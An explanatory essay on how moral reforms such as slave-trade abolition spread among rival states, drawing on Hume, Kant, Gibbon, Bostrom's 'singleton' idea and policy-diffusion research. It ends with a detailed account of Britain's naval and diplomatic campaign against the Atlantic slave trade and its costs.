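# How Competition and Emulation Among States Spread Moral Reforms

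## How could rivalry among states improve morals?

States often change their laws on moral questions because of what other states do, offer or threaten. In 1923, for example, Ethiopia promised to act against slavery in order to enter the League of Nations, the association of states that the victors of the First World War had founded three years earlier. Its regent, Ras Tafari, wanted the standing that membership carried and some protection against the European empires on his borders. British anti-slavery campaigners wanted the League to supervise Ethiopia, where slave-raiding was widespread, and in July a member of the House of Commons asked whether the League could use the country's admission to end slave-holding there (Hansard, 1923). According to *The League of Nations, Ethiopia, and the Making of States*, a history of the episode, Ras Tafari applied on 1 August, agreed on French advice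 to a declaration that Ethiopia would "endeavour to secure the complete suppression of slavery", and won a unanimous vote. Ethiopia had more difficulty fulfilling the promise, and in 1935 the British foreign secretary could not say how well its measures were working (Hansard, 1935).

A moral reform is a change in law or practice that its advocates defend as ending a wrong. It need not be an improvement; American campaigners defended the prohibition of alcohol as ending a wrong. Diffusion occurs when one state's adoption of a policy changes the chance that another adopts it, through threats, rivalry, observed results or plain imitation. The end of the slave trade, votes for women and the abolition of the death penalty all spread partly by diffusion. If states reform partly in response to one another, a world with a single government might keep its moral mistakes for longer.

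### The correction argument

According to the correction argument, several independent states make moral errors easier to notice and reverse than one world authority would. The argument has four parts (variety, comparison, pressure and refuge), and a world may have only some of them.

Variety comes from independent states trying different practices. A government that wants to free its serfs or let women vote has to persuade or overrule its own people, but not the rest of the world. Suppose each of twenty states has a 5 per cent chance, in a given generation, of abandoning some bad practice. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one state abandons it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A single world government with the same 5 per cent chance would most likely keep the practice. The advantage is smaller if the twenty states take their opinions from one church or one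 great power, because they then behave more like one state than like twenty. The same calculation applies to inventing new cruelties, so variety by itself produces more errors as well as more corrections.

People can then compare the results. A neighbour's experience can settle factual questions on which the defence of an old practice relies, such as whether a country can grow sugar without slaves or whether murders rise after hanging is abolished, though it cannot settle whether slavery or hanging is wrong. Comparison improves morals mostly by removing excuses for a practice and by showing people who grew up with it that others manage without it.

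Rivals and neighbours also put pressure on states that are slow to reform. They may invade, withhold trade or membership in their organisations, or grow richer. A government that is falling behind then has a reason to change, even if moral arguments have not persuaded it. This pressure is a poor guide to morals, though, because it favours only reforms that make a state stronger or better regarded.

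Finally, dissidents can find refuge abroad, where they can publish, organise and wait for change at home. A government that drives out enough of its people also loses their work. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin ranks the end of emigration as a graver but less likely danger of world government than the stifling of diversity and competition.

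A paragraph in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, comes closest to a modern statement of the whole argument. If a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, competitors may overtake it, other states may intervene, some of its people may leave, foreign technology may spread into it, and more flourishing societies may inspire reform or revolution. His main example is economic failure, which sooner or later weakens a state. The argument is harder to apply to a moral error that doesn't weaken the state, and its eighteenth-century versions differ in how they handle such errors.

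### Hume, Kant and Gibbon on a divided Europe

David Hume, in *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* (1742), held that nothing favours politeness and learning more than "a number of neighbouring and independent states, connected together by commerce and policy". He considered emulation among such states an obvious source of improvement, but put more weight on the limits that small territories place on power and authority. In a large state, each act of oppression affects some distant part, so the majority does not notice, and no province knows whether the others would join a revolt. In a small state, everyone hears of it immediately. By authority, Hume meant the influence that reputation gives a famous teacher or a dominant school. Rival nations are too jealous to accept one another's opinions on trust, so a fashionable doctrine meets resistance at some border, and only "nature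 and reason", or something very like them, can win acceptance in every state.

Hume valued neighbouring states at least as much for refusing to copy each other as for copying. His examples are the foreigners who found the weak points in Descartes' philosophy, which the French had embraced, and those who gave Newton his severest examination. China, by contrast, had one language, one law and one set of manners, so the authority of Confucius spread easily across the empire, and later generations did not dare to dispute it.

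Hume was writing about learning and taste, and his closest example to a moral one was the theatre. He said the English had grown ashamed of their licentious stage by looking at the French. In his next sentence the French learn from their neighbours that their own theatre is too effeminate, which suggests how easily such comparisons follow fashion. Extending his claim from science to morals also needs an argument that he does not give. A foreign astronomer can check Newton's predictions against the sky, but no equally plain test exists for a law on slavery or marriage. The check on power extends to morals more easily, since oppression is itself a moral wrong. But that check depends more on small territory and slow news than on the number of states, and a large country with a free press might have it too.

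In the Eighth Proposition of *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Immanuel Kant argued that rivalry among states might lead even a ruler with no interest in morals to reform. No state can neglect its internal development without losing influence over the others. A government that stops citizens from seeking their own welfare in their own way reduces the energy of the whole country, especially its commerce, and weaker commerce makes the state weaker abroad. Kant therefore argued that rulers who want power gradually lift restrictions and come to permit general religious freedom, provided they understand their own interest.

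This reasoning holds only where liberty makes a state stronger and its ruler can see that it does. Where a wrong benefits the state, the same rivalry gives the ruler a reason to keep it. Kant also did not think that rivalry could make people good. In the Seventh Proposition he complains that states waste effort on expansion that should go into educating their citizens, and he dismisses good behaviour without a good disposition as "pretense and glittering misery". He wanted the contest to end in a league of nations with a common law and a united power behind it, though he saw a danger that under such an arrangement "the vitality of mankind may fall asleep".

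In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) Kant argued that a league of states must not turn into a single state. Separate states without a federation live in a condition of war, but he still preferred them to a universal monarchy formed when one power outgrows the rest. He argued that laws weaken as territory grows, so such a monarchy becomes a soulless despotism that uproots the seeds of good and then collapses into anarchy. He hoped for a peace that rests on lively competition rather than on the exhaustion despotism brings. Kant also held that no state may interfere by force with another's constitution, even when it finds the neighbour's customs scandalous, though it may hold the neighbour up as a warning. This view still allows states to improve through comparison and the pressure of a rival's success.

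The historian Edward Gibbon argued that other states could restrain a tyrant through shame and offer his victims refuge. In *Of the Constitution of the Roman Empire in the Age of the Antonines* (1776), a chapter of his history of Rome, he wrote that a modern tyrant would feel some restraint from the example of his equals, the dread of censure, the advice of allies and the fear of enemies. The tyrant's victim could escape across a border to safety, a new fortune and "the freedom of complaint". *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West* (1781) also credited "the mutual influence of fear and shame" with restraining the abuses of tyranny in Europe. Shame matters because it can discourage wrongs that do not weaken the state committing them.

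Gibbon did not think unified rule was always worse than division into rival states. He named the years between the death of Domitian and the accession of Commodus, under absolute emperors, as the happiest in human history, but objected that this happiness depended on the character of one man. The European kingdoms whose manners he praised were competing for the profits of the Atlantic slave trade when he wrote.

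James Dunbar, a Scottish philosopher, applied the argument to the whole world. He wrote in *Of the Farther Tendency of Local Circumstances* (1780) that a universal empire would have been fatal to "the improvement and liberties of mankind". He also argued, as the others had not, that a legislator can remake a small community from within, but a reformer of a large state needs contact with more enlightened regions. Peter the Great travelled abroad to study foreign trades and laws, and invited foreign craftsmen to Russia to teach by example. The ruler of a world empire would have no foreign country to learn from. Dunbar admitted that China was an awkward case for his argument, because it had combined great extent with a very long period of public contentment.

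### One dominant state and one world authority

A hegemon is a state strong enough to set and enforce many of the rules that others follow. A unipolar system has many states, one of which is far stronger than any other. Bostrom introduced the word "singleton" for something different, a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that does little more than guarantee security. It may also contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

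The difference therefore depends on whether any power remains outside the control of the strongest one. This affects each part of the correction argument.

| | Several rivals | Unipolar world | Singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | Each state makes its own laws | Other states can still differ, though many follow the leader | As much as the authority allows |
| Comparison | Across many states | Across many states | Between regions, or with the past |
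| Pressure | States press one another | The leader presses the rest, who have little hold over it | Only from within |
| Refuge | In a rival state | In states that can afford to offend the leader | Nowhere outside |

Gibbon's account of Rome shows how weak these protections can become, even in a world with several states, if none of them can refuse to hand over a fugitive. Gibbon called the world "a safe and dreary prison" for the emperor's enemies, though Rome never ruled all of it. Hostile tribes and dependent kings lay beyond the frontier, but a fugitive could not live among the tribes, and the kings would gladly hand him over in return for the emperor's protection.

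Bostrom allows that a singleton might also form without conquest, either because all sufficiently advanced cultures come to accept the same values or because a single self-enforcing moral code spreads everywhere. States would form a singleton in this way if they copied one another's reforms until they all shared the same morals. Copying a reform also makes states more alike, which leaves less of the variety from which the next reform would have to come.

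Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did, makes the old question a practical one. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that could give one agency a decisive lead, and he thinks that surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton perpetually stable. That would be lock-in, in which values or institutions become extremely hard to change for a very long time. Kant expected a universal monarchy to fall apart because it would be too large to govern, but size would not be an obstacle if machines could watch and administer any territory equally well. But Bostrom also argues that a singleton could stop arms races and solve other coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve.

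The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), argued that a totalitarian state with freer rivals faces a dilemma over succession. It must either expose its future leaders to outside influences, which weaken their faith in the system, or fall dangerously behind. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma because it would have no rivals. Somin made a similar argument on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, but guessed that even an established world government would have much less than a 50% chance of becoming totalitarian within a century or two.

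### What would count as evidence

Reforms that spread because of other states support the correction argument. Similar timing does not establish that influence, since neighbours may reform together because they have all grown richer or read the same books. Better evidence would be that a government changed course when a rival, a treaty or a membership condition altered what it stood to gain, or that it studied a foreign law before drafting its own. Even Ethiopia's promise to the League is a mixed case. Menilek, who later became emperor, had formally prohibited the sale and purchase of slaves in 1875, so the League obtained a renewed commitment to a policy that already existed on paper, along with outside oversight.

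Reforms that arose without other states count against the claim that rivalry is necessary. Every reform that spreads has a first adopter, which had no earlier adopter to copy. If domestic argument, religion or revolt produced the reform there, they might also produce reforms under a world authority. In *Singleton*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, asks whether Britain would have grown more democratic in the nineteenth century without revolutionary France. He leaves the question open, since the change might have come faster or never. He proposes isolated societies as a test, most obviously Tokugawa Japan, but concedes that there is no good historical example of the kind he would most like to study, a large, isolated and recent democracy.

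Harmful practices also spread through conquest, competition and imitation. If persecution spreads this way as readily as its abolition does, rivalry speeds up moral change without improving morals. The correction argument can hold despite many such cases, but only if harmful practices spread less widely than reforms or states abandon them sooner. A list of successful reforms cannot establish this, because it leaves out the harmful practices that states adopted from their rivals and kept.

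## How do policies pass from one state to another?

A government may adopt another country's reform because a stronger state insists on it, because a rival has gained an advantage from it, because it has worked abroad, or because states the government admires already have it. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) called these mechanisms coercion, competition, learning and emulation, and proposed a way to test for each. Their paper, *Introduction*, opened a symposium on why free markets and democracy spread so widely in the late twentieth century, but the same mechanisms can spread moral reforms. Ethiopia's promise to the League of Nations involved both coercion, because it was a condition of membership, and emulation.

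### The four mechanisms

In coercion, a powerful state, or an organisation it influences, pressures a weaker state to change its policy. It can threaten force, attach conditions to loans and trade, or control the expert advice that the weaker government receives. The weaker government may think no better of the policy than before, but refusing would now do it more harm. To show that coercion occurred, researchers have to identify who applied the pressure, establish that they favoured the policy, and trace how they applied it. The states that depend most on the powerful one should also be the most likely to adopt the policy. For example, if the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, spreads a policy by coercion, its neediest borrowers should adopt that policy most often.

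How often governments reform under outside pressure can overstate or understate the effect of that pressure. Some governments accept IMF loans because they want outsiders to impose conditions, which give them cover for reforms their voters dislike. Gilardi (2012) points out in *Transnational diffusion*, a review of the field, that lenders may also concentrate on the most stubborn governments. Real pressure then looks ineffective because its targets rarely reform.

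Competition can spread a policy even if nobody wants it to spread. A group of governments may all prefer to tax companies heavily, and can do so as long as they all do. If one cuts its rate, investors can move there for the lower taxes, and the other governments may cut theirs too without having changed their minds about what a good tax system looks like. Competition spreads a policy only if the policy affects something that states compete for, and does so soon enough for governments to care. States can then be expected to follow their closest rivals, whether or not those rivals are powerful. Gilardi's example is the bilateral investment treaty, which gives foreign investors legal protection. A country that sells mainly coffee to Europe is more likely to sign one if other sellers of coffee to Europe have signed, but not if the signatories sell steel to North America.

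A government that learns changes its beliefs about what a policy does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ministers think it 70 per cent likely that legal trade unions would drive investors away. A neighbouring country then legalises unions and keeps its investors. That outcome had a 30 per cent chance if the ministers' fear was right and an 80 per cent chance if it was wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, lowers their estimate to (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 47 per cent. The same result in a second, unconnected country would lower it to about 25 per cent. Learning should therefore lead states to copy policies that succeeded and avoid those that failed. The number of earlier adopters is poor evidence of learning, because it doesn't show how the policy turned out for them.

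Ministers see only part of the evidence and often give a vivid case too much weight. After Chile privatised pensions in 1981, its savings rose sharply, and other Latin American governments quickly judged the reform a success. Gilardi notes that the rise later turned out to have come mainly from other causes.

Emulation occurs when a state copies those it admires or wants to be counted among, whatever the policy's results. Its government tries to do what a proper modern state does, which experts, campaigners and international organisations help to define. If states emulate one another, they should tend to adopt policies at around the same time as countries that share their language, religion or memberships, even after researchers have allowed for trade ties and for how well the policy worked. They may also adopt policies that they can't carry out. Simmons and colleagues cite the sociologists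 Strang and Chang, who found that many countries ratified international treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but that ratification raised welfare spending only in developed countries. States can also copy carelessly. Venezuela copied its tax blacklist from Mexico so literally that the Venezuelan text referred to the Mexican constitution, and Venezuela blacklisted itself because it had been on Mexico's list.

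### Copying, coincidence and common shocks

States can also arrive at the same policy without influencing one another. In 1889 the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared laws of marriage and descent across many peoples, and the statistician Francis Galton objected that some tribes might have taken their customs from a common source, making them "duplicate copies of the same original". Twenty tribes with the same custom might then amount to one piece of evidence about its causes. Scholars still call this Galton's problem. Researchers who study the domestic causes of a reform try to correct for it. Those who study diffusion want to know how much of the resemblance comes from copying, so they start by assuming that every state decided alone and check whether the evidence contradicts that assumption.

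Before concluding that a policy spread from one state to another, researchers have to allow for domestic causes, such as rising wealth across a whole region. A common shock, such as a depression or a fall in transport costs, can also make states reform at the same time. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, compare such states to people opening umbrellas when it starts to rain. A worldwide shock raises every state's chance of reform in the same year, so researchers can compare states within that year to see whether those with more reforming peers were more likely to reform. This comparison fails if the shock hit only one region, because it then affected both a state and its peers.

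The shape of the trend also does not show whether countries influenced one another. The share of countries that were democracies rose from under 30 per cent in 1980 to almost 60 per cent in 2000, following the S-shaped curve (a slow start, a rapid rise, a levelling off) that scholars associate with diffusion. But a single shock would produce much the same curve if some countries responded to it faster than others.

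### A model of adoption

A simple model gives the chance that a state which has not yet reformed will do so in a given year:

yearly chance = baseline × exp(ρ × share of peers that have adopted)

The baseline is the state's chance of reforming if none of its peers had reformed, and it depends on domestic conditions such as wealth and the type of government. The function exp raises e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets, and ρ (rho) is the strength of the peers' influence. If ρ is zero, the exponential equals one and the state's peers have no influence on it. Researchers try to reject this assumption.

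If the baseline is 1 per cent and ρ = 3, figures chosen only for illustration, a state's chance of adopting the reform when 10 per cent of its peers have done so is 1% × e^0.3, or about 1.35 per cent a year. When 60 per cent have adopted it, the chance is 1% × e^1.8, or about 6 per cent a year. Over a decade, a state would have about a 13 per cent chance of reforming if adoption among its peers stayed at 10 per cent, and about a 46 per cent chance if it stayed at 60 per cent. In this model, peers' influence grows smoothly, without the tipping point that theories of a norm cascade assume.

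Researchers test different mechanisms by changing who counts as a peer. They give each foreign country a weight and use the weighted average of those countries' policies as the "share" in the formula. If the peers are neighbours, a positive ρ could come from almost any mechanism, since neighbours trade, quarrel, read each other's newspapers and experience the same shocks. Export rivals, which sell similar goods to the same buyers, make a better test of competition. Countries that share a religion provide a test of emulation, because a shared faith seldom changes what a country gains from a policy. Results for trade partners are ambiguous, because a partner may be a customer with demands, a source of information or a model to admire. A test of learning should weight countries by how well the policy worked in each.

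A model can include several of these averages at once. Simmons and Zachary Elkins did this for the foreign economic policies of 182 countries, in a study Gilardi calls path-breaking. A country was more likely to change its policy if its competitors for capital, countries of the same religion, or fast-growing countries had made the same change. This is some evidence that competition, emulation and learning all played a part.

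### What the symposium found

In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book that extended the symposium to seven policies, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons reported strong support for competition and emulation, but little for coercion or fully rational learning. After the United States cut its corporate tax rates in 1986, other rich countries cut theirs to keep their investors. Developing countries signed investment treaties when their export rivals did. Some of the evidence for emulation also came from economic policy, since countries with more American-trained economists were more likely to privatise state companies.

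Governments did learn from one another, but selectively. Those that reduced their public workforces responded to evidence that such cuts had helped other economies, and ignored evidence that larger public sectors had helped. What they learned depended on what economists already believed. The researchers who studied these cuts thought it unrealistic to expect governments to learn in a strictly rational way, because it has proved hard to show whether a policy such as privatisation works at all.

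The findings on competition apply poorly to moral reform. All the clear cases of competition involve policies whose effect on profits investors can easily judge. The book's two studies of political reform, on democracy and on the main international treaty on women's rights, found no sign of competition. Countries ratified the treaty more readily when many others had ratified it and when they belonged to more international organisations, which is consistent with emulation. A sceptic can reply that governments ratify easily because they face few consequences for breaking the treaty afterwards. Democracy spread among neighbours, partly because democrats could draw on support from across the border. In Paraguay, military leaders also saw from nearby transitions that giving up dictatorship need not end in a bloodbath.

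The evidence for coercion is weak partly because of which policies were studied. The IMF has avoided attaching political conditions to its loans, so there was little reason to expect the loans to make borrowers more democratic. The European Union did require current and aspiring members to let capital move freely, and the study of that policy found a strong connection between joining the EU and removing restrictions on capital.

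### Labour rights and trade

*Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) tested whether trade can spread a reform with a clearer moral purpose. It examined whether workers' rights to organise, bargain collectively and strike pass from importing to exporting countries, as exhaust rules did in the "California effect". Car makers had adapted to California's strict exhaust rules to keep a large market, and German manufacturers then lobbied for similar rules in Europe so that they would not have to compete with cheaper, dirtier cars. Labour rights are a harder case, because an inspector can test a car's exhaust but cannot tell from a shirt whether the factory dismissed its union organisers.

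The study followed 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. Coders searched reports by the US State Department, the International Labour Organization and an international union confederation for 37 types of violation. The types carried different weights, such as 10 points for a general ban on unions and 2 for violence against union members. The study divided the total into a score for laws, from 0 to 28.5, and a score for practices, from 0 to 27.5, and reversed both so that higher scores meant better protection. It then averaged the scores of each country's export customers, weighted by their shares of its exports. In 2002 the Democratic Republic of Congo, which sold 68 per cent of its exports to Belgium, scored 10.25 for labour laws, while its customers averaged 27.4.

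Each extra point in the customers' average score for laws was associated with a rise of 0.20 points in the exporter's own score after one year and 0.29 points after three. These estimates account for the exporter's earlier score, income, population, type of government, civil wars, foreign investment and trade agreements. A country's total trade made no detectable difference. The effect is useful to activists choosing whom to press, but it is not large. The customers' average would have to rise by nearly 8 points to move an exporter by one standard deviation (2.3 points) within three years. For practices, the estimate was 0.13 points after three years and statistically indistinguishable from zero before that.

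Labour rights might be shaping trade if buyers avoid countries that mistreat workers. To check for this, the researchers replaced actual exports with the amounts they would expect from distance, economic size, common language and similar factors, and the results hardly changed. But the finding on practices disappeared when they allowed for worldwide changes from year to year, and also when they instead allowed for cultural ties and membership of international organisations.

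The finding on laws survived both checks, but it relies heavily on comparisons between countries. When Greenhill and colleagues compared each country with its own past, they reported a significant effect only for a version that left out income and population. Countries that sell to buyers with strong labour laws may therefore differ from other exporters in some lasting way that the study missed. The positive estimate also means only that exporters come to resemble their customers, which could lower standards as well as raise them. Average scores fell slightly over the period. Greenhill and colleagues still think upward pressure is more likely, because governments seldom weaken labour laws on paper, though they may stop enforcing them.

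Several mechanisms could produce the same estimate. One is coercion by reward, as when the United States offered Cambodia extra access to the American textile market between 1999 and 2004 if the Cambodian government enforced its labour laws. International monitors checked compliance. Cambodia earned 80 per cent of its export income from textiles and clothing, and studies suggest that its factories respected collective rights to a high degree. When a clothing brand drops suppliers with bad records, the mechanism is closer to competition, because factories and governments then compete for the brand's orders. An exporting government might also copy its customers' laws simply because it admires them.

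Trade also spread labour rules before 1914. Huberman and Meissner (2009), in *Riding the Wave of Trade*, followed pairs of countries in that period and found that access to markets was an important means of persuading trading partners to adopt similar regulation. Cao, Greenhill and Prakash (2013) extended the question to human rights and found that trade improves an exporter's practices only if its customers' average respect for human rights is above a threshold. They had expected a threshold because human rights practices are deeply rooted in a society's customs and political institutions. If they are right, an exporter that turns to less demanding customers could escape the pressure entirely, even if some of its buyers still care about human rights.

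### Can researchers tell the mechanisms apart?

Gilardi accepts that policies spread, but argued in 2012 that nobody had produced conclusive evidence that competition, learning or emulation was the reason. Researchers often use the same measure for different mechanisms. Some studies treat the number of earlier adopters, or the average policy of other states, as a sign of norms, while a study of pensions treats it as a sign of learning and a study of capital taxes treats it as a sign of competition. Maggetti and Gilardi counted how often each measure was used for each mechanism in 114 articles published between 1990 and 2012.

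| Measure | Learning | Emulation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar position in a network of states | 6 | 12 | 13 |
| Geographic proximity | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| Joint membership of organisations | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Success of the policy elsewhere | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Number of previous adopters | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Trade flows | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Only evidence that states copy policies that succeeded elsewhere points fairly clearly to one mechanism. If two researchers find that states copy others in a similar position, one could easily report this as competition and the other as emulation. Gilardi (2016) still thought the field had struggled to get beyond showing that diffusion happens.

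This criticism especially weakens the symposium's conclusion about emulation. Researchers often infer emulation from the influence that remains after accounting for the other mechanisms, so a poor measure of learning makes emulation look stronger than it is. Simmons and colleagues had already acknowledged that the categories overlap, since the IMF can persuade as well as coerce, and there is no sharp line between imperfect learning and imitation.

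The best approach has been to design a study around one mechanism. The political scientist Craig Volden compared pairs of American states to see whether one changed its children's health insurance programme to resemble the other's. States were more likely to copy programmes that had reduced the share of poor children without insurance, which is good evidence of learning. This also shows that learning needs separate jurisdictions, though they need not be sovereign. Gilardi used the same method to study cuts to unemployment benefits in rich countries. He found that right-wing governments paid more attention to how such cuts had affected elections elsewhere, while left-wing governments paid more attention to the cuts' policy effects. Learning about electoral effects helps politicians stay in office but may do nothing to correct a moral error.

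If states first adopt a reform because it works and later because respectable states have it, its success abroad should matter less to late adopters. Gilardi and two co-authors looked for this decline in hospital financing reforms and found instead that success mattered more over time.

Case studies can supply evidence that national scores leave out. Starke (2013), in *Qualitative Methods for the Study of Policy Diffusion*, argues that they can detect diffusion and distinguish its mechanisms. Cabinet papers, for example, may record whether ministers discussed a lost market, the results of a foreign law or their country's reputation. Even good records can leave the mechanism uncertain, because ministers may have several motives and give whichever one will persuade their colleagues.

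## How did the abolition of slavery spread?

Britain gave up the Atlantic slave trade in 1807 and spent the next sixty years trying to make other states do the same. It relied mainly on coercion, backed by the world's strongest navy, and acted against its own commercial interests. British ships had carried 52 per cent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were still rising. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Kaufmann and Pape call the campaign the most expensive moral effort abroad in modern history and ask why a state would undertake it.

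### Reputation, rivalry and the first bans

In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown traces organised British opposition to slavery to the quarrel with the American colonies. Many Britons disliked slavery before the 1770s but did nothing about it. During the quarrel, each side used slavery to embarrass the other. Samuel Johnson asked why the loudest demands for liberty came from slave-drivers, and colonists replied that British merchants had sold them the slaves. Slavery became a question of national character, and after Britain lost the war, opposing it offered a way to restore the country's moral standing. Brown uses "moral capital" to mean the credit that people earn by taking up such a cause, which they can use for other purposes.

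In 1792 Denmark became the first European state to ban its subjects from the Atlantic slave trade, with effect from 1803. Danish ministers expected Britain and France to ban the trade soon, and feared that a British ban would suddenly cut off the supply of slaves to planters in the Danish West Indies. They therefore gave the planters ten years' notice and lent them money to buy more slaves in the meantime. A statistical model that counts only earlier adopters would show no foreign influence on Denmark, because Denmark was responding to bans that Britain and France had not yet passed.

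The British ban took longer than the Danes expected, partly because of France. The House of Commons voted for abolition in 1792, but the bill stalled in the House of Lords. A pamphlet published late that year accused the campaign's leaders, William Wilberforce and Thomas Clarkson, of being Jacobins, and the cause looked even more dangerous when revolutionary France abolished slavery. After Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, the rivalry with France helped the campaign, because British abolitionists could present their cause as proof of their country's moral superiority.

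### Religion and coalition politics in Britain

Kaufmann and Pape found that campaigners from other countries had very little influence on British policy. American Quakers supplied some of the early literature, and two of them were the first to petition Parliament, in 1783. After that the movement was British, and most of its organisers and money came from Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers). Dissenters believed that God punishes nations as well as individuals. They saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church, which owned two slave plantations on Barbados, as part of one corruption that endangered every English soul. Kaufmann and Pape argue that this fear, more than concern for Africans, explains why Dissenters were willing to accept such heavy losses, since people rarely do so purely to benefit foreigners.

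The Dissenters were never close to a majority. In 1807 the three largest sects made up about 3.5 per cent of adults. They succeeded through what Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll", in which a party backs a group's cause to gain from its popularity, not in exchange for the group's votes on other issues. The abolitionists in Parliament had no such votes to trade because they agreed on little besides slavery. By 1806 the popularity of their cause was valuable because the government had suppressed other reform societies during the war and needed to show that it listened to the public. Ending the slave trade would do most of its damage overseas, without disturbing power at home. A new coalition, dominated by Charles James Fox's Whigs and led by Lord Grenville, was also the first government determined to pass abolition.

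After slaves revolted in Jamaica in 1831, planters' militias killed hundreds of black people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches, which disgusted much of the British public. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to much of the middle class, including many Dissenters, who now made up about 21 per cent of the electorate. In 1833 abolitionists presented Parliament with 5,020 petitions carrying nearly 1.5 million signatures. Parliament then voted to free the slaves in stages and to pay their owners £20 million.

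Brown's account is compatible with Kaufmann and Pape's. They asked whether foreign activists and their arguments had changed British policy, while Brown describes how a dispute with a rival changed what slavery meant to Britons. A country can adopt a reform because of how it compares itself with others, even if it ignores their campaigners and does not copy their laws.

### Treaties, courts and patrols

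Until 1814 the navy could attack most foreign slave ships because Britain was at war with the countries that owned them. In peacetime a warship had no right to stop a foreign merchant ship, so Britain needed the consent of each slave-trading state. It began by asking for a promise to end the trade, and sometimes paid for one, as when it gave Spain £400,000 in 1817. By 1826 the United States, France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil had agreed in principle to give up the trade.

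These promises meant little unless someone enforced them. British diplomats therefore sought a right of mutual search, under which the warships of either country could stop and search merchant ships flying the other's flag. They also wanted "mixed" courts, in which judges from both countries decided whether to condemn a captured ship. The treaties had to let a court condemn a ship that was plainly fitted out to carry slaves, even if it had none on board. Otherwise a captain could wait off the African coast with an empty hold, and a warship that searched him would have to let him go.

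No major slave-trading state accepted all of these terms at first. Slavers switched to whichever flag still protected them, often the American one. From 1811 to 1850, the trade carried an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic per decade.

From about 1835 Britain used more force against the slave trade. It had kept fewer than ten ships off West Africa, but it kept about thirty there from 1844 to the early 1850s. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and in 1842 Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. Sullivan's *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade* records that in 1845 Brazil declared that its treaty with Britain had lapsed and closed the mixed court in Rio de Janeiro. Parliament responded with the Aberdeen Act, which allowed the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships and British courts to try them. In June 1850 British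 warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships there. Brazil had banned the import of slaves in 1831 but had mostly ignored the ban. In September 1850 it passed a new law and enforced it.

Cuba, a Spanish colony, was then the last large importer. The United States agreed to mutual search in 1862, during its Civil War, and Cuba banned further imports in 1867. Slavery itself lasted in Cuba until 1886 and in Brazil until 1888.

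For part of this time, British demand for sugar undermined the navy's efforts to suppress the slave trade. In 1846 Parliament began to phase out the duties that had favoured sugar from British colonies, and demand for slave-grown sugar rose. By the late 1840s West Africa was exporting more than 78,000 slaves a year, almost as many as at the peak of the trade in the 1780s. *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846* (2025), which uses monthly prices and import volumes from 1840 to 1853, treats the act as a trade reform with tragic consequences for third parties.

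### Suspicious rivals

French and American governments suspected that Britain wanted to search foreign ships in order to control the seas. France had agreed to mutual search in 1831, but French newspapers and politicians turned against the agreement after the British navy stopped French merchant ships, and Britain had to accept its suspension in 1845. The dispute helped keep Britain and France apart, and Britain turned to Russia, its main strategic rival, for an alliance. In 1841, Britain's attempt to check whether suspected slave ships had a right to fly the American flag contributed to a war scare with the United States. In 1858, Britain began to seize slave ships in Cuban waters, but withdrew because the American reaction raised fears that the United States might take Cuba.

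British pressure also made the work of French abolitionists harder. They had to keep their distance from British societies and could not admit that France was behind England in anything. In the mid-1840s, some of them used the rivalry to support their cause, arguing that France should free its slaves before Britain could stir them to revolt in a future war. France freed its slaves in 1848, but Kaufmann and Pape credit that year's revolution, not the abolitionist societies.

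The existence of many independent states protected slave traders as well as dissidents. A slave captain could avoid capture by switching to another country's flag, because the law of the sea treated sovereign states as equals and barred even the world's strongest navy from stopping him.

### What the campaign cost

Kaufmann and Pape estimated what Britain lost in each year from 1808 to 1867, as an average share of its national income.

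| Source of loss | Per cent of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Income from trading slaves and supplying slave traders | 0.55 |
| Exports to West Africa that Britain lost | 0.17 |
| Exports to its West Indian colonies that Britain lost | 0.54 |
| Business of shipping sugar | 0.23 |
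| Extra cost of sugar to people in Britain | 0.24 |
| Published total | 1.78 |

The items in the table add up to 1.95 per cent. The published total equals the sum without the exports to West Africa, perhaps because these overlap with the supplies to slave traders. Both figures are far higher than what rich countries now spend on foreign aid. Aid that did not require the recipient to buy from the donor averaged 0.23 per cent of rich countries' national product from 1975 to 1996. About 5,000 British people also died in the campaign, mostly from disease.

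The estimate depends on how much British trade would have grown if Parliament had not acted, which nobody can observe. It also counts lost profits from slave trading as a cost, although abolitionists denied that anyone had a right to them. More importantly for the spread of abolition, Britain would have borne most of these losses even if it had reformed only at home. Ships, courts and diplomacy cost only 0.05 per cent of national income, less than a thirtieth of the total. The reform was expensive and spreading it took little money, but the effort to spread it led to thousands of deaths and damaged relations with other powers.

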